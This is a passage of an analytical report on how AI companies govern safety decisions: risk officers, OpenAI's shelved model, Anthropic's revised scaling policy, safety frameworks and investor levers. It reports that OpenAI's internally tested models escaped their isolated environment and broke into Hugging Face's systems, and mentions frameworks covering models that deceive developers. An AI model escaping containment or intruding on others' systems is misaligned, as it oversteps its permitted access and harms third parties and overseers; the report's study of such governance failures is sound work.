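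The public accounts attribute the decision to OpenAI as a company, so it is unclear which person or body made it. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, called it "seemingly unilateral", but was contrasting it with a decision by government. OpenAI's safety framework gives the final decision to the company's leadership, so leadership most likely decided on the advice of its safety staff. Kolter's committee could also have required the delay, or caused it by asking questions. Jain's public role fits a decision that began with the safety staff, but a company would probably choose its head of safety to explain such a decision whoever had made it.

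If Jain recommended the halt and Altman accepted it, this would be the clearest known example of a risk officer's advice stopping a major AI release. The decision was commercially risky. OpenAI made it the day before its developer conference, and some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic, Jackson reported.

The decision probably cost OpenAI less than it appeared to. OpenAI already had a strong new model on sale, GPT-6 Astra, which it had released on 3 September. It planned to keep the same underlying model and correct its behaviour, and a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026). Investors had also begun to react badly to news about unsafe models.

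OpenAI had already slowed down once that summer, in August, when it paused parts of its work on the first Astra model over concerns about the model's hacking ability. This may have been the first public case of a leading developer pausing work for that reason, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). OpenAI added safety testing and released the model within weeks, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Management announced both slowdowns, so neither shows whether a guardian could have imposed one that management opposed.

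### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI had a strong reason to be careful by then. In July 2026 it disclosed that models it was testing internally had got out of their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI took about a week to realise its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had reported the attack publicly.

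Not For Private Gain reconstructed the earlier warnings from OpenAI's disclosures and press reports. Staff had noticed unusual behaviour in May without understanding its significance. In late June, responders linked suspicious activity to a particular test but advised that stopping it "was not required". After a server crash in early July, OpenAI patched the problem and resumed testing within days. Shortly before the attack, OpenAI's head of safety systems had announced that he was leaving.

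It isn't publicly known whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee about these warnings. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the investigation. Kolter's right to see the directors' safety information can't alert him to a problem the directors haven't heard about.

The committee's best-known work also happens just before a release, but this harm happened during testing. The most important decision may have been the responders' judgment in June that the test could continue. A risk officer with authority to stop a test, and a rule requiring staff to report such warnings immediately, might have helped more that week than any board power.

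The committee may lack the staff to catch problems like this. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that wants stronger oversight, found no public sign that the foundation employs anyone to help it oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the Musk trial that the foundation is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The coalition is not a neutral judge, and OpenAI could be supporting the committee without saying so. But two directors who joined both boards in July run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The attorneys general also required the foundation to name a second independent director by late October, and as of September it had not done so.

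### Three dismissals at OpenAI

A risk officer may rely on researchers to report problems, so the researchers' job security matters too. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

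The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak reported being told the problem was the way of communicating with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

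Outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company may legitimately protect secrets, such as details of unreleased models, and a researcher can break a reasonable rule with good motives. A company could also use such a rule to get rid of someone inconvenient. HBOS and Paul Moore had a similar dispute in 2004, and the company commissioned the investigation in that case too.

Kolter's committee has no obvious role in settling the matter, because the powers that the attorneys general protected concern models and safeguards, not staff. California's whistleblower protections cover reports to the authorities and to certain people inside the company, so they may not apply to a conversation with a private evaluator. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the dismissals could weaken internal warnings, because a researcher who isn't sure what they're allowed to share may tell METR less or leave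 a worry out of an email to the risk officer. OpenAI could reduce that fear by letting an independent director review any dismissal of safety staff before it takes effect.

### The Pentagon dispute and the case for conviction

In *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, whose abstract appeared on LexBlog, Andrew Goldblatt of UCLA argues that leaders' conviction, not corporate form, explains why Anthropic and OpenAI responded differently to the US Department of Defense. In February 2026 the department pressed Anthropic to drop its bans on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, at a commercial risk that Goldblatt calls existential. OpenAI has the most elaborate mission controls in the industry, but it did not visibly resist the government's demands.

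Nothing in Anthropic's charter seems to have required the refusal, which supports Goldblatt's view. But OpenAI may have resisted in private. Not For Private Gain has asked whether the safety committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, and without an answer it's hard to say the committee failed. The dispute was also about a customer's demands, so it may not be a good guide to how either company would treat a risk officer who wanted to delay a launch.

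It is also hard to predict how a leader will act on strong convictions. In the same month that Anthropic refused the Pentagon, it dropped its commitment to hold back regardless of what competitors did. Amodei led the company through both decisions, and both are defensible, but an outsider who knew only that he had strong convictions could not have guessed which commitment the company would keep.

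Conviction also achieves little without control of the company. DeepMind's founders wanted independence for years, but Google refused it. OpenAI's directors told staff in 2023 that dismissing Altman was the only way to defend the mission, but he was reinstated within days. Amodei could act on his convictions because he ran Anthropic, and its status as a public benefit corporation may have helped.

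A chief executive's conviction helps a risk officer most when the two already agree, so the officer needs support from someone else when they disagree. Goldblatt allows for this, arguing that structure can't prevent failure but can make it visible and attach consequences to it.

### Decisions that others had to carry out

The table compares four occasions when directors used a formal power against the business side, or asked it to wait.

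| Case | What the directors did | What they needed from others | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben & Jerry's, 2008 | Objected to closing a plant | Unilever had to leave the plant open | The plant stayed open |
| Ben & Jerry's, 2021 | Refused to renew a licence | Unilever had to give up the Israeli market | Unilever gave the licensee the business |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Dismissed the chief executive | Staff and Microsoft had to accept a new one | The board reversed itself in five days |
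| OpenAI's safety committee, by May 2026 | Formally requested two delays | Management had to wait | Kolter reported no pushback |

The directors succeeded in the two cases where they only needed the company not to do something, and failed in the two where they needed people who disagreed with them to cooperate in a large change. This favours giving a risk officer or committee the power to delay, because a launch that needs their approval stays on hold until they give it. Directors who can only replace the chief executive also have to win over the staff.

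The interventions that succeeded may also have cost the companies less. One plant mattered little to a company of Unilever's size, and the delays at OpenAI may have been short. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost more, but management seems to have agreed with it. There is still no public example of a guardian at an AI company imposing an expensive delay that management opposed.

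## How public commitments tied to capability thresholds have changed

A risk officer who wants an expensive delay has to persuade people who stand to lose money from it. A company can try to settle that argument early by announcing what it will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. The risk officer then has to prove only that the model meets the announced condition, not that a delay is wise.

Leading AI developers began publishing commitments tied to capability thresholds in 2023 and have since rewritten most of them. The revisions show which commitments the companies were prepared to keep as their models became more dangerous and their competitors got closer.

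### If-then commitments

When Anthropic announced the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), it described the original as a set of "if-then" commitments. For example, if a model could seriously help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have strong filters against dangerous requests and strong protection against model theft before releasing it. Anthropic grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-2 for its existing models and ASL-3 for models that crossed the weapons threshold. It left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it better understood what models at those levels could do.

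Anthropic hoped that engineers would build safeguards sooner if a launch depended on them. It also hoped that competitors would copy the policy, and that a crossed threshold would give governments evidence to act on.

Under an if-then commitment, the dispute becomes whether the model has crossed the threshold. If crossing it means a costly pause, the company has an incentive to conclude that the model falls just short. According to GovAI, Anthropic gave this perverse incentive as one of its reasons for abandoning the original design.

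### Eight revisions in under three years

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a log of every revision since September 2023. The board had to approve each one.

| Version | Tightened or clarified | Loosened |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | New threshold for AI research; written reports on capabilities and safeguards; more duties for the RSO | Full testing every six months, not three; fewer fixed rules for tests |
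| 2.1, March 2025 | New weapons threshold; two separate thresholds for AI research | No duty to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2, May 2025 | | ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Risk Reports; a public roadmap of safety goals | Pause commitment removed; many future safeguards became recommendations |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Clearer AI research threshold; a statement that Anthropic may pause at any time | |
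| 3.2, April 2026 | The Trust may request external reviews and must approve the reviewers | |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Revised threshold for novel weapons; revised rules for reports on single models | |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Duty to disclose redactions | Narrower AI research threshold; fewer staff see full Risk Reports |

Several of Anthropic's revisions came close to a model launch. Version 2.0 took effect a week before an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, version 2.2 eight days before Claude Opus 4, and version 3.0 a week after Claude Sonnet 4.6. Version 3.3 came within about two weeks of a new flagship model, judging by the dates in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026). The timing is weaker evidence of a connection than it looks, because Anthropic now releases models so often that a revision on a random date would usually fall within a few weeks of one.

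In October 2024 Anthropic admitted four lapses in its first year under the policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, changed a test without updating the policy, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and designed one set of tests without the safety margin that the policy called for. Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk, which seems fair. But it dealt with three of them partly by revising the policy. For instance, it extended the deadline it had missed by three months.

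Version 2.1 removed a more important duty on 31 March 2025. Anthropic had promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below, so its first ASL-3 model would have required tests for ASL-4. It released a model under ASL-3 less than two months after dropping that promise. Anthropic said that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat groups, so it would review the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

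### The safeguards Anthropic activated in May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards. It applied this stricter level as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that the model could help an amateur build a weapon, though it hadn't shown that the model could. This is the best example so far of a capability threshold changing what a company did. Anthropic said the policy had pushed it to build increasingly accurate filters for dangerous biological and chemical content, and it has kept them since.

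Anthropic probably kept the promise partly because doing so was manageable. It had announced the promise 20 months earlier, which gave its engineers time, and it later described the costs as reasonable. It also didn't have to delay a launch for months while a rival sold a better product.

Eight days before the release, Anthropic also made the standard easier to meet. Version 2.2 no longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with privileged access. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that these people were more likely to get around the filters than to steal the model. The argument is reasonable, but a risk officer would have found it more convincing if Anthropic had made it a year before the deadline.

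### The February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened by calling the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, removed the commitment.

The main reason Anthropic gave was a collective action problem. The danger to the public depends on what every developer does. If one careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the company that paused loses its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

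Anthropic gave three other reasons. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, especially in biology. Models now passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic couldn't argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial gave unclear results, and by the time such a trial ends, more powerful models are available. Second, American politics had turned against regulation. Third, some of the higher safeguards looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research organisation RAND had described its top security standard, meant to stop the most capable states from stealing a model, as "currently not possible".

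These are good reasons to doubt that the old policy would have worked at the highest levels, but weaker reasons to remove the pause commitment, because a company that can't build the safeguards could still keep its promise by not building the model. Anthropic's case for removing the commitment therefore depends mostly on the claim that its own pause would make the world less safe.

Version 3.0 also replaced the threshold for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Under the old policy, such a model would have required an "affirmative case", a written argument that Anthropic had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the change, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that it was becoming increasingly difficult to be confident. By the time it replaced the threshold, Anthropic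 had done some of the work that an affirmative case would have required, by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. It also kept all its existing safeguards.

### What replaced the pause commitment

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, Anthropic plans to maintain at least ASL-3 protections, but security strong enough to resist the most capable states is only a recommendation for the industry. Version 3.0 also introduced the Risk Reports.

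Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals with target dates, which the company calls "not hard commitments". Anthropic has met some of them, including launching a set of ambitious security research projects by April. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met another on 6 October, almost three months early, by building an automated system to find ways around its biological weapons filters. The system had to match the combined findings of outsiders in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays people to find such weaknesses. Anthropic set these goals and judged the results itself.

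Three other commitments depend on competitors. They use the term "highly capable" for a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research.

- If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
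- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay.

A promise to match careful competitors makes sense when each company would pause if the others did. But none of these commitments requires a delay in a close race against even one careless company, which is when a risk officer is most likely to need help. Anthropic also has to judge its competitors' safeguards from outside, and it concedes in its policy that it often won't have enough information to do so.

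The rewrite changed what the RSO can argue in a disagreement with the chief executive. Under version 2.2, the RSO could say that the company had promised not to launch without certain safeguards and didn't have them. Under version 3.0, the RSO has to argue that the risks outweigh the benefits, and the chief executive can reasonably reply that a competitor would impose the same risks anyway. If that reply plays a major role in the decision, the Trust must approve the decision.

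A public commitment gives a risk officer little authority if the officer no longer supports it. Jared Kaplan, as RSO, presumably helped to propose the rewrite, and he certainly defended it. Semafor quoted an executive, whom TIME had identified as Kaplan, saying that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz accused Anthropic of breaking promises that many people had relied on in important decisions, including where to work and whom to support politically. At least one critic recalls Anthropic employees saying explicitly that outsiders should hold the company to the RSP, regardless of any vaguer assurances it had given before.

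*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by an Anthropic employee, says that Anthropic's policy had always included a warning that the company might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. This is only partly true of the first version. As GovAI explained, the 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. In version 2.0, Anthropic widened the exception to cover any competitor that passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, so the policy was a weaker promise in 2025 than in 2023.

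Anthropic's rules let its board rewrite the policy, so the rewrite didn't break them. But Anthropic called the policy a public commitment in the opening of version 2.2, while putting the exception in a footnote. GovAI thinks many readers took the pause commitment to be binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. The critics seem right that Anthropic benefited from appearing to promise more than it had.

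GovAI's researchers came to view the new policy more favourably as they studied it. They had doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they thought it better for the company to admit that it might not than to leave the promise in place and use the exception later, which would have tempted it to understate how much its models added to the total risk. For the public, an honest weak policy may well be better than a strong one that nobody intends to follow. A risk officer might still prefer the strong one, because a chief executive who didn't want to pause would have to break it or publicly invoke the exception.

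The change seems to have cost Anthropic little money. Nine months later, it sold shares to the public at a valuation of about a trillion dollars. But it lost goodwill. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described the company as losing allies in the safety movement that had helped create it.

### The threshold Anthropic reached in November 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy kept one threshold for automating AI research, and the company redefined it twice in the next five months. A company crosses the threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI has dramatically accelerated progress.

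"Dramatic acceleration" means, roughly, two years' progress in one. If developers normally triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their methods each year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the pace would mean two ninefold gains in a year, or 81-fold. AI must also plausibly have caused much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

Version 3.4 clarified that the total rate of progress has to double to cross the threshold. If other sources of progress slowed to half their old rate and AI made up the difference, progress would be twice as fast as without AI, but Anthropic would not have crossed the threshold. The company reasoned that such a trend might continue without speeding up, whereas the threshold was meant to catch the start of self-reinforcing progress.

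That revision took effect on 8 July. Anthropic's next Risk Report, which described its position on 15 July, put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, the outside evaluator, calculated from the unredacted version that Anthropic's own figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't. With the figure so close to the limit of 2, small choices about definitions can decide whether the threshold counts as crossed.

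On 2 November Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three days later, estimated the acceleration at about 1.9 times and possibly as much as three times. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment.

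On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model with different safeguards, and said that the model didn't meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026) objected to that decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The next day Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold after all, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner pointed out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about the company's direction. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

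Anthropic deserves credit for making the determination from a forecast rather than waiting for proof. But the determination restricted Anthropic much less than it would have under the old policy, which would have required the company to stop until it had matching safeguards, unless it used the exception. The new policy requires plans for stronger security, detailed logging of AI development, alignment tests and further reports, but it doesn't require a pause unless one of the competitor-dependent commitments applies.

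On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its unilateral pause commitment. The statement had more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November, according to the Center's newsletter. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, publicly condemned Anthropic the same day. Its chair, Max Tegmark, claimed that Anthropic was telling potential investors that self-improving AI gave it a competitive advantage, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

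Amodei defended Anthropic's record against such criticism in his November essay. He wrote that the company had often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, and that responsible practices spread because competitors want the same staff and customers. He still thought a general pause was infeasible and undesirable, but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is also an if-then commitment, but it depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, so a risk officer can't show that its condition has been met.

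The policy permitted the pause in new releases that Eadicicco reported at the end of the month, but doesn't seem to have required it. Management therefore chose the timing and terms of the pause, which came nine months after Anthropic stopped promising one.

### OpenAI's framework and the "critical" model

OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It graded a model's danger as low, medium, high or critical in each of four areas. OpenAI would release a model only if every grade was medium or lower with safeguards in place, and would stop developing a model if any grade remained critical.

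The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework kept only the high and critical levels and stopped tracking persuasion, one of the original four areas. A high rating requires safeguards before release, and a critical rating also requires them during development. A new clause let OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

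OpenAI made its promise depend on what competitors do ten months before Anthropic rewrote its policy. OpenAI must announce any adjustment to the promise, which helps a safety adviser because the chief executive can't quietly use a competitor's launch as an excuse. But OpenAI's leadership decides whether the conditions for an adjustment have been met.

The framework has had some effect. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as high-risk in biology and turned on the matching safeguards, although it had no definite evidence that the agent could help an amateur cause severe harm. As with Anthropic's ASL-3 decision two months earlier, the precaution didn't stop the launch.

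A dispute in February 2026 was less reassuring. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as high-risk for hacking. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had released it without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that the framework required, and had therefore also broken California's SB 53. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement covered only models that could also work autonomously for long periods. This reply resembles the tactic Schelling described, in which a negotiator reinterprets a commitment in order to retreat from it, although OpenAI may really have meant the rule that way.

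In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which is narrower than the Preparedness Framework. Having two documents may weaken a risk officer's authority if colleagues can argue that the narrower one contains the company's real obligations. This matters more where the law requires a company to follow what it publishes.

The most serious test came with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated critical for hacking before it had written the safeguards for that level. The April 2025 framework called for OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified those safeguards. OpenAI responded in August by pausing some training and evaluation work.

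So OpenAI, a leading developer, did interrupt work after reaching a threshold, which is more than most critics of voluntary commitments would have predicted. But the 2025 wording called for a halt, and OpenAI paused only part of the work, for no more than a few weeks. OpenAI does seem to have been honest in its rating. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) found that both models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had no active defenders. It considered the result consistent with the critical rating.

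### Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. The revisions added risks such as models that deceive their developers or manipulate people on a large scale. In the February 2025 version, Google described the safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too. Google made this collective-action argument a year before Anthropic did but attracted much less criticism, probably because it had never made a promise as firm as Anthropic's.

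Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but took about three weeks to publish a first, brief account of its safety tests. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused it of violating the commitments it had made at an international summit in Seoul. Google said it was meeting them. Publishing a test report on time is much easier than delaying a model, so a risk officer whose company publishes late has little reason to expect it to delay a model.

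### How outsiders score the companies

Several groups have tried to measure compliance across the industry. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises the companies made to the White House in 2023, using only what they had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. On protecting models from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

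A zero here can mean that a company has poor security or that it has good security but doesn't discuss it. Companies that publish a lot also tend to score higher under this method, which may partly explain why OpenAI did so well.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025, and four more joined later. By GovAI's count, 12 of the 20 signatories had published one by early 2026.

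*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve documents against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that combined the best existing practice from all twelve would have reached only 52%. Almost none of the companies had set a numerical limit on the risk they would accept, or stated the level of capability at which they would stop development. Those two items would be the most useful to a risk officer in an argument about a launch.

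The Future of Life Institute publishes an AI Safety Index, in which a panel of experts grades companies using published evidence and the companies' answers to a survey. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI both received a C+, the highest grade among the eight companies, and Google DeepMind received a C. No company received better than a D for its plans to control AI that exceeds human abilities. Eleven months later the institute condemned one of the two top scorers, which suggests that a high rank on the index offers little reassurance.

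These studies mostly count documents and disclosures. None of them covers a decision in which safety and revenue conflicted, so a company could score well on all of them and still overrule its risk officer whenever a delay became expensive.

### A shared limit

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that several AI companies jointly commit to limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The companies would raise the limits over time, and each would have to show adequate safeguards before passing one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

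With a shared limit, a chief executive couldn't tell the risk officer that competitors were going ahead if they had stopped at the same point. Anthropic and OpenAI have both used that argument to weaken their own promises. The limit would also need to be easy to measure, or the companies would have the same disputes that Anthropic had over a factor of 1.97.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Lower scores mean better predictions. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and has tended to fall as models become more capable.

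Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. It could also push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for succeeding. That training can make a model much better at hacking or research without improving its ability to predict text, so a company could stay below the limit while its models became more dangerous.

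Kaplan's objections are strong, and he has spent two years working with thresholds as a risk officer. He is also an executive and major shareholder of the company that the limit would restrain. The companies would have to find a better measure, and then decide who judges whether a company's safeguards are adequate. If each company judges its own safeguards, its risk officer will face the same pressure at the shared limit as at a private one.

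## What investors have asked of AI companies

Anthropic could drop its pause commitment in February 2026 because nobody outside the company had the power to enforce it. If it had made the same promise in a contract with an investor, it would have needed that investor's consent to drop it. AI companies need a lot of money, so an investor who cared about safety would have bargaining power.

An investor could support a risk officer in several ways:

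- A funding agreement can pay out in instalments, each of which depends on the company having followed its own safety rules.
- A loan covenant is a borrower's promise that lets the lender demand early repayment if the borrower breaks it. The borrower could promise not to release a model over the risk officer's written objection.
- A director whom an investor appoints can take the officer's objection to the board.
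- Shareholders can vote for a proposal that strengthens the officer's position.
- Investors who lose money can sue the company for misleading them about safety.

Investors usually profit from an early launch, so they might waive a safety condition without asking for anything in return. That could make the condition a weaker commitment than the one in Thomas Schelling's example of a house buyer, who bets a third party that he won't pay more than a set price and would have to pay to cancel the bet. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, Microsoft, the company's largest investor, helped him return.

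### SoftBank's condition for OpenAI

In March 2025 the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, including up to $10 billion from co-investors. Up to $20 billion of the total depended on OpenAI restructuring its for-profit arm. The first $10 billion was due in April. According to SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), the second payment would be up to $30 billion if OpenAI restructured by the end of the year, or in some circumstances by early 2026, and $10 billion otherwise.

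OpenAI completed the restructuring in October. SoftBank paid its remaining $22.5 billion on 26 December, which brought its stake to about 11%, according to SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025).

This is good evidence that a funding condition can influence how an AI company governs itself. But SoftBank used its condition to make OpenAI a more conventional investment, and its announcement mentions no safety condition. The restructuring gave two attorneys general the chance to protect the safety committee's powers, though SoftBank doesn't seem to have asked for that.

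A safety condition on a $20 billion investment may not stop a company from overriding its risk officer to gain $6 billion. If the company loses the investment, it keeps the shares it would have sold, so it loses only the extra cost of raising the money elsewhere. That cost is small when other investors are eager to buy. A safety condition would therefore work best on a company that was short of cash.

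No public funding agreement for a leading AI developer appears to make money depend on a safety condition. Private agreements may do so, but companies rarely publish these contracts. SoftBank's next $30 billion for OpenAI came in instalments, so it could have been tied to such a condition. But SoftBank's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026) gives only one term for the next $10 billion, a planned date. SoftBank also borrowed the entire July instalment, which may make it less patient about delays.

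Some existing contracts could make it harder to delay a launch. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing, and that some of its agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand. Missing certain payments could trigger defaults on other agreements, and the company could lose access to computers. A long delay that reduced revenue could cause such a default, while a reckless launch that sold well would not. The danger is remote for now, because Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand by Mowshowitz's count.

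### Votes on AI proposals

Shareholders of listed companies can put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting. Most are not binding, even if they pass. The table shows votes on AI at three large developers, mainly from *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote. The human rights figure comes from PRI, an investor network backed by the United Nations.

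| Proposal | Company | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Report on how AI and data centres affect climate targets | Amazon | 20.1% in 2025, 18.4% in 2026 |
| Report on how AI and data centres affect climate targets | Alphabet | 7.4% in 2026 |
| Report on how AI and data centres affect climate targets | Meta | 6.9% in 2026 |
| Report on the risks of misusing outside data in AI | Alphabet | 12.4% in 2025, 12.3% in 2026 |
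| Report on the risks of misusing outside data in AI | Meta | 9.9% in 2025, 10.2% in 2026 |
| Independent study of AI-driven advertising and human rights | Alphabet | 14.3% in 2025 |
| Make the board's audit committee responsible for AI | Alphabet | 3.7% in 2026 |
| Create an AI advisory council for workers | Amazon | 0.001% in 2026 |

None of these proposals would have let anyone delay a model. The proposal on Alphabet's audit committee came closest, but it won little support. Glass Lewis suggests that investors don't like to overrule a board unless the proposer has identified a clear problem, and that audit committees may already have too much to do.

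When founders control most of the votes, the totals understate support among other shareholders. At the time of the 2026 meetings, Mark Zuckerberg controlled 60.8% of the votes at Meta, and Alphabet's founders controlled 52.9% at Alphabet. A proposal to give every Alphabet share one vote won 31%, but *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) estimates that it would have won about 96% without the ten-vote shares. If the holders of those shares also opposed the AI proposals, excluding their votes raises support for the data report from 12.3% to about 38%, and for the audit committee proposal from 3.7% to about 11%, so both would still have failed. Anthropic's founders could defeat a proposal in the same way.

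In 2024, a shareholder proposal on AI and misinformation won 56.3% of the independent votes at Meta and 45.7% at Alphabet, according to Open MIC's *2024 Shareholder Votes Send Strong Message to Meta and Alphabet* (2024). Fortune (2024) reported that a similar proposal at Microsoft, which has no controlling founder, won 21% in December 2023. Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta then fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. The proposals changed, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that investors worry less about AI. But the large fund managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street have also pulled back from environmental and social proposals, according to Insurance Journal's *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals* (2026).

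Companies can also keep a proposal off the ballot more easily than before. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets, used to review companies' requests to exclude proposals. In 2025 it agreed to only five of Amazon's twelve requests. It stopped reviewing such requests for the 2026 season, and none of the seven proposals Amazon wanted to exclude reached a vote.

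### Suing over safety statements

A company can lawfully sell shares in a dangerous business if it describes the dangers honestly. If it misleads investors and they lose money, they can sue without waiting for a regulator. The number of such lawsuits about AI has grown from a handful a year to more than a dozen, according to Secretariat's *Trends in AI-Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025* (2026). Some allege that companies failed to disclose AI risks.

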